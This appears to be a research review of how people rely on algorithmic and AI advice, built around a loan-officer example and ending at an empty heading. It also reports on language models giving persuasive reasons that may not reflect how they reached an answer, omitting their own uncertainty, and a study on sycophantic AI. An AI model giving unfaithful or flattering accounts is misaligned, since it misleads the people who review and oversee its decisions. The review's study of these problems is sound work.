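In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read the same almost exactly correct advice, and then guessed again. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, read advice of 163 and settled on 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds, for a score of 0.45. The average score was 0.45 when the label said the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it said the advice came from other people. The researchers found similar gaps for predictions about pop charts and romantic attraction. When they asked 119 academics to predict the romantic attraction result, the academics on average expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

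These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 experiments who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose the model more often than they chose the human forecaster. Later papers have often cited those experiments as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, but the experiments did not show this.

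The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Both findings matter for loan officers, who are experienced and will compare the model with their own judgement. More recently, *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many, but far from all, moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

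Seeing errors doesn't always put people off. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, people followed the model more after learning that it had got one prediction in five wrong. The form of the task may be one reason. The MBA model missed the true percentile by about 23 points on average, so people saw it miss repeatedly, whereas a yes/no model with 80% accuracy is right most of the time. Participants judging the speed daters could also accept or reject each prediction separately, which may have made the errors easier to tolerate.

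### Which mistakes cost the most trust

Two systems with the same error rate can seem more or less accurate depending on which mistakes they make. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed 225 people the output of fictional classifiers that labelled sentences about shopping as being about either laptops or jackets. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time. One made its mistakes on sentences that people find easy, such as a request for lots of pockets and a hood. Another made them on difficult sentences, and the third on sentences that could describe either product. The easier a classifier's mistakes were for a human to avoid, the less accurate people thought it was.

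The experiment measured impressions of accuracy, not reliance, but it suggests how a reviewer's view of a system could become distorted. If a model mistakes the baker's annual sales for her personal income, a loan officer will probably notice, correct the error and think less of the model. The officer is more likely to miss a subtle misjudgement of how risky bakeries are, and that error may not reduce trust in the model at all.

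The size of an error does not reliably predict how much trust people lose, since people in the 2015 experiments forgave their own larger errors more easily than the model's smaller ones. The consequences of an error may matter more. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an earlier study of a system that found meeting requests in emails. People judged it more accurate when it was set to avoid missing meetings than when it was set to avoid false alarms, perhaps because deleting a false entry is less trouble than missing a meeting. Other researchers have argued, without demonstrating it, that people generally mind false alarms more, so which kind of error people mind more may depend on the system.

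If a system's accuracy is stable, an early mistake should lower a reviewer's trust more than a late one. Suppose a loan officer gives a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy the same weight as having seen the system get nine out of ten cases right. If the first new recommendation is wrong, the record becomes 9 out of 11, or 82%. If the mistake comes after 100 new cases, 90 of them right, the record goes from 99 out of 110 to 99 out of 111, a fall of less than one percentage point. It is unclear whether people respond this way. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, an automated aid made most of its mistakes early for one group and late for the other, and trust ratings stayed flat in both.

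*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes reduce trust by breaking expectations. 218 people read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rated how suitable each was, from 0% to 100%. They also saw an algorithm's rating of each applicant. Three of the algorithm's ratings matched a benchmark set by six psychology graduate students, and the other three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five factors, such as work experience and final grade, had affected each of the algorithm's ratings.

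Participants found the algorithm's inaccurate ratings more surprising than its accurate ones (3.36 versus 2.74 out of 5) and trusted them less (2.53 versus 2.97). Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points when it was inaccurate and by 15 points when it was accurate. They could therefore respond to errors, but they also departed quite far from accurate ratings.

Hunsicker and colleagues detected no remaining effect of accuracy on trust once they accounted for surprise. Surprise explained about 5 points of the 12-point effect on behaviour. They suggest that the algorithm's number also acted as an anchor, pulling people's ratings towards it whether or not it surprised them. The evidence that surprise causes the loss of trust is not conclusive. Participants answered one question about surprise and one about trust at the same time, so one answer could have influenced the other,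 and the researchers made surprise central to their explanation only after collecting the data.

The bar charts were meant to make errors easier to spot. For an inaccurate rating, a chart might show that an applicant's English had counted against them, even though the CV listed them as fluent. But people who saw the charts did not find inaccurate ratings more surprising, and they stayed closer to those ratings than people who saw no charts. The charts made no clear difference when the ratings were accurate. Hunsicker and colleagues were not testing a prediction when they analysed this effect, so the result needs to be replicated.

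If surprise does help people catch errors, they need to form their own expectation before they see the system's output. A loan officer who sees "refuse" before opening the baker's file may never form one.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers who seldom see a mistake have less reason to look for one. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* explains this with a simple model in which a reviewer either accepts the AI's advice or makes the effort to find the right answer. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the advice is wrong is greater than the effort of checking, measured as a share of the value of a correct decision. If the effort equals 10% of that value, a reviewer should check advice that has a 15% chance of being wrong and accept advice that has a 5% chance. If checking always reveals the right answer, the reviewer with the worse advice will always decide correctly, while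 the one with the better advice will be wrong 5% of the time.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job and choose whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The CVs came from data on people who had taken an international maths test, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew which. They got feedback on the first 12 CVs but not on the other 32, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table shows estimates for those 32 CVs, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

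| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent longer on each CV than recruiters with the 85% AI, but the evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, the group with the 75% AI did about 0.2 points better, which is borderline. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary for managers, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time spent but not for accuracy.

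The better AI may not have made recruiters less attentive. Recruiters who used it spent about as long on each CV as recruiters with no AI, so the group that worked harder is the unusual one. The 53% figure is also puzzling, because recruiters who accepted so little of the AI's advice would have had to catch nearly all its mistakes to be right 75% of the time. That seems unlikely for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own.

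That 72% also undermines the model's assumption that effort reveals the right answer. Someone who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time, well above what recruiters achieved with either imperfect AI. The results therefore give an employer little reason to choose a worse system, but they suggest that a better one may bring much smaller gains than its accuracy implies, since ten extra points of AI accuracy produced no detectable improvement in recruiters' decisions.

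The effect also depended on experience. The 75% AI raised accuracy by about 3 points among recruiters who reported a lot of hiring experience, and by almost nothing among the rest. The near-perfect AI raised it by 11 points in the experienced group and 17 points among the rest. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters' greater willingness to depart from the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is wrong often enough.

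The task took about an hour, so it can't show how months of nearly faultless recommendations affect a reviewer's attention. If a loan officer reviews 40 files a day and the system is wrong once in 100 cases, an error will come up about every two and a half days. An officer who has stopped checking won't notice these errors, which is one reason a bank might plant known errors among the files.

### The mistakes a lender never sees

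In some of these experiments, people saw the right answer immediately after each practice case, but a bank that approves a loan may wait months or years to find out whether the customer defaults. If it refuses the loan, it usually never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The errors a loan officer sees are therefore a biased sample of the model's errors.

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, 80 of whom would repay, and the officer follows the model every time.

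| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Model refuses | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model is right about 63 + 13 = 76 applicants. But the bank observes only the 70 loans it made, of which 63, or 90%, turn out well. It will eventually see the seven bad approvals, but it can't learn from its repayment records that 17 of the model's 30 refusals, more than half, were wrong.

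Defaults take time to happen, so the model's early record looks even better. If only two of the seven defaults have happened after three months, 68 of the 70 loans appear sound and the model seems 97% accurate. An officer who judges the model by results will therefore trust it most early on, when there is the least evidence. As the other defaults happen, the officer may become warier of the model's approvals, but will get no such evidence about its refusals.

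Officers can learn from only some of their own overrides. If an officer approves the baker against the model's advice and she later defaults, the bank will know that the override was a mistake. If the officer turns down someone the model would have approved, nobody will find out whether that person would have repaid. An officer could wrongly turn down many such applicants and see no reason to stop.

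If another lender gives the baker a loan, her credit record may later show whether she repaid it, though the amount or interest rate may differ. The bank could measure more directly how often its refusals are wrong by approving a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. With the figures above, about 13 of every 30 such loans would default, so this test would be expensive.

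## Do explanations help reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones?

In most recent experiments, explanations led people to accept more recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Explanations are more helpful when people know enough to find fault with them or can easily check them against documents. A loan officer, for example, may not learn for months whether a recommendation was right, but could catch a bad one before the decision went out if its explanation were visibly bad.

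### What different explanations can reveal

Some explanations are factor weights, numbers that describe how much each input raised or lowered the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the ideas behind LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods of calculating them. To explain why a scoring model refused the baker, LIME would make many slightly altered copies of her file, record the model's output for each, and fit a simple formula that imitates the model for applicants like her. The formula's weights are the explanation, but they describe the formula, which may match the model poorly.

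SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a total among contributors according to what each one adds. Suppose the model puts the risk of default at 10% for an average applicant, 18% given only the baker's low income, 14% given only her high debts, and 30% given both. Income adds 8 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 12. Debts add 4 or 12 points, for a value of 8. The two values add up to the 20-point gap between the baker and the average applicant.

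An officer who sees these values in a bar chart knows to check the income figure first, which could expose a typing error. But the officer can't tell from the chart that 8 of the 20 points arise only because low income and high debts occur together, since the method splits those 8 points equally between the two bars. The officer also can't tell whether applicants like the baker really default 30% of the time, because the values describe what the model did with its inputs, whether or not the model is any good.

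Another kind of explanation shows similar cases. The bank could show the officer five earlier borrowers who resembled the baker, three of whom defaulted. The officer can then judge whether they were like her, perhaps noticing that the three who defaulted all ran restaurants. But unless the model works by comparing cases, the examples don't show how it reached its output. The examples also leave out everyone the bank refused.

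Language models can explain a recommendation in ordinary sentences, such as "the applicant's income has fallen for two years and no longer covers her existing debts". These explanations are the easiest to read but the hardest to interpret. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that a language model produces both its recommendation and its reasons by generating probable text. The reasons make a plausible case for the recommendation but may not describe how the model arrived at it.

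A bank can also have a language model turn SHAP values into written narratives. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found such narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. The narratives also tended to improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but they didn't change how often people agreed with the model.

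### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful.

A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input. If a language model's explanation for refusing the baker is her debts, the tester can delete the debts from her file and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the debts weren't necessary for it, though they could have been one of several sufficient reasons. The tester can also add something that should not matter, such as a note saying that a senior colleague favours refusal. If the note changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation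 is incomplete. The results of these tests are hard to interpret, and one chapter of the thesis is about whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable when applied to a model's step-by-step reasoning.

An explanation can also leave out a model's uncertainty, as in a fact-checking example from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). A language model rated as false the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The model's certainty, calculated from its internal probabilities, was only 31%. Asked to explain its verdict, it gave three points, all supporting "false" and none expressing doubt. Participants in the study could see the 31% on the same screen, but a reader with only the three points would have thought the matter settled.

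Good writing can also mislead people assessing explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether written explanations with high quality scores, all of them for a model's forecasts, were useful in five tasks. A high score did not reliably mean that an explanation was useful, and explanations could be reassuring when the model had failed. The judges were language models, so the effect on human reviewers is uncertain.

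Faithfulness alone wouldn't solve the reviewer's problem, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision can still be persuasive. Reviewers would be helped by explanations that were worse when the recommendation was wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students, who each analysed 80 chest X-rays, some with explanations and some without. Explanations improved their performance when the explanation and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. Error-filled explanations of right answers harmed performance, as did correct explanations of wrong answers, which misled people into agreeing. A loan officer could be misled in the same way if a model refused a baker a loan and truthfully explained that her sales had halved last year. The sales could have halved because her shop was closed for six months to install a bigger oven.

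### More agreement without better decisions

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early draft, describes the study closest to a reviewer's job. It took place in a real competition, the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. To decide which entries met the minimum standard for the next round, 72 experts and 156 community members judged 48 proposals against a list of criteria, some factual and some matters of opinion. GPT-4 recommended that each proposal pass or fail. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons.

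Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 3,002 screening decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They found that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Screeners who also saw the AI's reasons complied even more often, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendations. Reasons had more influence when they were persuasive or consistent across criteria.

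The results changed between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes what appears to be a later draft, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. In both versions, adding reasons increased compliance without improving decision quality. The versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI, so it would be unwise to rely on either answer.

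According to the later draft, the damage came mainly from wrong recommendations to reject, which screeners were less likely to override when they had written reasons. The researchers think these screeners were reading the reasons instead of checking the proposal. In lending, banks rarely discover this kind of error.

A screener's decision counted as correct if it matched the verdict of an independent expert panel. Nobody knows which rejected ventures would have succeeded, and a screener who disagreed with the panel about an unusual idea may sometimes have been right. This uncertainty matters less for comparing the conditions, because the panel's verdicts were the same for all of them.

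### When a good argument counts as extra evidence

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations change people's beliefs, which can show how explanations do harm. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases with five possible drugs for a patient, such as a 68-year-old with a previous heart attack and high blood fats. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice with or without its reasoning, and then divided the points again. They earned more for putting more points on the right drug. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, while students had averaged 61.7% on an earlier test without help.

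The table shows the average probability that students put on the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | No reasons | With reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The largest changes were among students whose first answer differed from the AI's, and reasons moved these students toward the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. When students began with the wrong drug and the AI was right, reasons raised the probability they put on the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. When they began with the right drug and the AI was wrong, reasons lowered that probability from 35.7% to 21.3%.

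On average, reasons still helped. The AI was right in about 73% of cases, so the net effect was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, a gain of 3.3 points. With effects of this size, reasons would improve average accuracy for any system that was right more than about 44% of the time. But this calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. If a mistake from following wrong advice does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as one from doubting right advice, reasons do more harm than good overall. A bank that loses five times as much on a default as on a lost customer could easily be in that position if most of its model's errors were bad approvals.

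To see how reasons change a decision, suppose a loan officer reads the baker's file and thinks there is a 40% chance that refusal is right. The model then recommends refusal. Since there are only two options, Bayes' rule gives the officer's new estimate:

new chance = (first chance × accuracy) ÷ (first chance × accuracy + (1 − first chance) × (1 − accuracy))

If the officer treats the model as 73% accurate, the result is 0.292 ÷ (0.292 + 0.162), or 64%. If the officer treats it as 79.2% accurate, the result is 0.317 ÷ (0.317 + 0.125), or 72%.

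The second figure comes from the students. Khanna and colleagues used each student's estimates before and after the advice to work out how accurate the AI would have had to be to justify the change. When the AI gave wrong advice, students treated it as 79.2% accurate on average if it gave reasons and 75.8% accurate if it didn't. Using 75.8% would take the loan officer to 68%, so about half of the officer's excess confidence would have been there without the reasons. The difference between the two averages could be due to chance, although the fall in accuracy on wrong advice is statistically clear.

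The students had five drugs to choose from. If the AI's errors are spread evenly across the four wrong drugs, it will rarely recommend the same wrong drug that a student had in mind, so agreement is stronger evidence than it would be with only two options. A student who gives a drug a 40% chance of being right should move to 88% when an AI with 73% accuracy recommends it, and would move to 91% if they thought the AI was 79.2% accurate. The same overestimate of accuracy would shift the student's confidence more in a yes/no decision.

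Even there, the inflated accuracy doesn't always change what the officer does. Whether the refusal has a 64% or a 72% chance of being right, the officer would accept it if all errors were equally bad. Under that assumption, the officer should accept a recommendation if the chance they first gave it of being right was greater than 1 minus the model's accuracy. That cut-off is 27% at 73% accuracy and about 21% at 79.2%. An officer who begins by giving refusal a 25% chance of being right should end at 47% and approve the loan, but with the inflated accuracy would end at 56% and refuse it. The reasons therefore change decisions that the officer had fairly strong grounds to override.

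It can be reasonable to trust a recommendation more because the reasons for it are convincing. People who don't know what they are talking about often hesitate or contradict themselves, so a good argument from a colleague is some evidence that the colleague is right. The loan officer's jump from 64% to 72% would be justified if convincing reasons accompanied right recommendations about 1.4 times as often as wrong ones. Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that GPT-4o's reasons are equally convincing on average whether its recommendation is right or wrong. If so, how convincing the reasons are is no evidence that the recommendation is right, and a reader should ignore it. The assumption may be too strong for expert readers, who can sometimes spot a medical mistake in a fluent paragraph.

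Showing the AI's probabilities did not solve the problem. Some students saw advice such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A" instead of a single drug. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered the percentage these students put on the right drug by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made the harm worse. But the difference between the two effects could easily be chance, and without reasons, the students who saw probabilities did better than those who saw a single drug. When the AI was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and reasons still put 11.6% on the right drug, while those who saw a single drug without reasons put 10.4% on it. If anything, these results favor showing probabilities.

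### Following more without discerning better

If the problem is that written reasons are persuasive, plainer wording might help. Marusich and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o explain its predictions in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Some of the 320 participants saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. After some practice, each participant judged 20 cases and was told after each one whether they had been right. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a class.

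None of the explanation styles measurably changed accuracy. Neutral explanations raised reliance, mildly persuasive ones probably did too, and extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone. Reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. So neutral wording doesn't seem to keep people from relying more on wrong predictions, and immediate feedback wasn't enough to prevent it either.

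The extreme style may also have wasted time, since people took much longer to decide after reading it. About 23% of participants in the two persuasive conditions beat the AI's accuracy, compared with 30% or 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation or none, but this difference could be due to chance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations improved accuracy, but for an unhelpful reason. In the experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high, as three independent experts had already done. GPT-5.1 also judged each price and was right for 75% of the cars. Some people saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, two separate AI verdicts (one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications), or both additions.

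| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discernment | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

From the first row to the last, the share of correct decisions rose by about 5 points. People accepted 9.6 points more of the right advice and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice, so their ability to tell the two apart barely changed. Accuracy improved because there was three times as much right advice as wrong advice. Accepting all the advice would have given 75% accuracy, higher than any group achieved.

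The explanation alone raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.9%, so it accounts for less of this rise than one would expect from the headline figures. Explanations added about 3 points on average across people with and without the separate verdicts. This effect passed the test Mishra and colleagues had planned but would be borderline under a stricter one. There was no clear sign that explanations had a different effect when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

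People followed the AI more when the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not predict whether the overall verdict was right. They didn't follow it less when the verdicts conflicted. Outside an experiment, two separate assessments that agree may well be more reliable, so trusting agreement could be a sensible habit that failed here, but ignoring disagreement is harder to defend.

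These results fit older research. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions brought no measurable further improvement. Most of that research used factor weights or similar methods, so the problem predates fluent language models. In the job-application experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, bar charts of factor weights kept people closer to the algorithm's inaccurate ratings.

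Explanations can also make people reject more advice without making them better at rejecting the wrong advice. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which people saw explanations that highlighted either gender or factors relevant to the task. Those who saw gender highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate. A reviewer may have good reason to object to a model that uses gender, but that objection applies to the whole model and doesn't identify which of its recommendations are wrong.

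### Does expertise protect reviewers?

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI's help. They saw the AI's answer alone, with example images of similar conditions, or with reasons written by a language model. When the AI was right, written reasons improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone or the example images did. When it was wrong, written reasons reduced their accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the answer alone. These figures are for lay people, and reviewers who know the subject should be better at spotting a bad reason.

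Physicians were harder to mislead when the reasons contradicted their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written reasons and by 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance, but their confidence matched their accuracy better with reasons. This may be useful even if decisions don't improve, because a loan officer who knows which decisions are doubtful could send those to a colleague.

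A study of melanoma, a skin cancer, is more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's answer alone, on a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions. The gain was statistically significant but uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Even if the average gain is real, a hospital couldn't assume that explanations would help any particular doctor. We also can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from catching the AI's mistakes.

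In Khanna and colleagues' study, students who were good at the task but appropriately unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from seeing the AI's reasons when it was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Overconfident students with little skill gained the most overall. This was an exploratory comparison within a group of students, so it doesn't contradict the physician results. But it suggests that knowledge may not protect reviewers who lack the confidence to act on it. For example, a junior loan officer may correctly suspect that a seasonal business looks worse in March than it is, but drop the objection after reading a well-written explanation.

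Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations selectively, for example only when the AI is very confident or only to less skilled reviewers. They estimated the benefit by simulating these policies with the experiment's data, not by trying them. The first policy would depend on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and withholding explanations from skilled reviewers might be hard to justify to them.

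### When checking is cheaper than starting again

A more hopeful argument is that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task, and that explanations may fail to reduce over-reliance when they save no work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* presents this argument through the researcher Vasconcelos, who published on the subject with colleagues in 2023. Vasconcelos discusses an earlier experiment in which people worked with an AI on a reading task. They could check its answer by doing the reading themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so Vasconcelos was not surprised that people accepted the answer without checking it.

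Dell'Acqua's rule for when to check assumes that checking reveals every error. If it reveals only some, checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × share of errors that the check would reveal > effort of checking

Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of applicants like the baker. Reading her whole file would reveal any error but takes effort equal to 15% of the value of a correct decision, so the officer does better to accept the recommendation without reading the file. Now suppose the explanation names the figure that mattered most and links to its source line in her bank statement. Following the link takes effort equal to only 2% of that value. If half of the model's errors are misread figures that the link would expose, the check is worth 5% and the officer should make it. If only a tenth of the errors are, the check is worth 1% and the officer should skip it.

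The link therefore has to be both quick to follow and likely to expose a mistake. A written paragraph with no links may take too long to check, since the officer can verify it only by opening the file. It may also fail to expose a mistake, because a reader can check what it mentions more easily than what it leaves out. If the model has ignored the baker's new contract to supply a hotel, nothing in its account of her debts will lead the officer to the contract.

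Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment partly tests this. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw no real explanation. Everyone could open two documents on the same screen containing the evidence the AI had used. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

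Having the evidence close at hand seems to have made people much more likely to check it. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. The tasks and participants differed, but we would expect this gap if whether people check depends on how much effort it takes.

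Explanations made no detectable difference to reliance.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The explanations did change how much people read. With no explanation, people opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% for those who saw reasons for the certainty. People who saw explanations read less and judged about as well, which could be seen as a success. Some said they had found errors by noticing that an explanation didn't match the documents. But the written reasons also partly replaced the evidence. The researchers had lightly edited these reasons for consistency. If a system's reasons were less accurate, reviewers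 who read only the reasons might miss more errors.

Discernment was 37 points, far higher than the 12 or so in the used-car study. The experiment can't show whether the evidence caused the difference, because every group had it. People could also choose "do more research" with no downside for themselves, which made it easy not to accept a doubtful verdict. A loan officer with forty files waiting has a strong reason not to choose that option.

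In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants to decide for themselves whether each claim was true, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. To steer them towards the AI, the researchers instead asked whether they would use its verdict, and limited them to five minutes per claim. The original task may be closer to what a bank wants from a reviewer, which is one reason to consider asking for the officer's own judgement first. Explanations also can't help reviewers who prefer not to look at them. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, discusses this habit.

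Evidence can mislead as well. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the documents' sources, and many people complained that this made the documents hard to trust. Some looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents with statistics more, although they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. A loan officer who follows a link to an income figure would need to see whether the figure came from the baker's tax return, the baker's own estimate or another model.

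## Does an audit trail change how much reviewers trust a system?

There is very little direct evidence on whether an audit trail changes how much reviewers trust a system. An audit trail is the linked series of stored records that lets someone reconstruct a system's decisions later. The most relevant experiments test related questions, such as whether a certification label raises trust or whether people make fewer mistakes when they must explain themselves. None of them tested loan officers on the same model with and without an audit trail.

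A log of the model's decisions could affect the officer reviewing the baker's loan in three ways. Knowing that the bank keeps the log could make the model seem respectable. The officer could also use the log as evidence of how the model handled earlier applicants. If the log includes the officer's own choice, it makes the officer accountable, because a manager or auditor could later ask about that choice.

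If an audit trail works only as a signal, it should raise trust in all of the model's recommendations equally, so it shouldn't help reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If it works as evidence, it should bring trust closer to the model's real reliability, which may mean lowering it. It should also help reviewers tell right from wrong recommendations if the log shows which kinds of case the model gets wrong. If it works by making reviewers accountable, it may not change trust at all. An officer who expects questions has a reason to check more carefully, but also a reason to pick whichever answer is easiest to defend. If that answer is to agree with the model, the officer will accept more of its recommendations, both right and wrong.

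### Labels as signals

Telling a reviewer that a model's decisions are logged is a bit like putting a certification label on the model. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*. A label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. But it eased worries about privacy and data protection more than doubts about the AI's performance, and performance is what a reviewer most needs to know about. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports three more studies in which a simple label raised trust and the intention to use AI.

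*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring behaviour rather than intentions. In the study, 520 people in Germany were asked to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. The adviser was a human for one group and an investment program for the other three. One of those three groups was told of no quality checks, one read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, had certified the program, and one read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

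| Investment program | Trust (1–5) | Sense of understanding it (1–5) | Average invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated checks | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

The differences in trust and in money invested could easily be due to chance. People did feel they understood the verified program better than the unchecked one, although knowing that a proof exists doesn't explain how a program picks investments. The descriptions may have weakened the labels' effect by stating their limits. For example, people who read about the certified program also read that certification did not ensure it worked correctly.

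Results affected trust much more. Participants then learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year over five years or lost 3% a year, and their trust ratings differed substantially depending on which they read. This fits the speed-dating experiments, in which a model's observed accuracy tended to affect trust more than its stated accuracy.

According to Tausch and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues also found that AI certification labels had no effect. The study explained this with a "tipping point", where a label raises trust in a system people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes the idea differently, with labels working best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at both extremes. Either version could reconcile the conflicting results, but neither helps a bank much unless it knows how trusted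 or trustworthy its own model is.

Labels can also change what people think of a system without changing their behavior much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an AI that tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Among 2,610 participants, warnings that disclosed this tendency lowered trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18. They had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. A bank that announced an audit trail and then surveyed its officers might likewise find that their trust had risen, even if they accepted the same recommendations as before.

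Logging also may not justify much more trust, because it is evidence of quality only if good systems are more likely to have it than bad ones. If every lender has to keep records, reviewers can't tell whose model is better from the fact that the records exist.

### Past decisions as evidence

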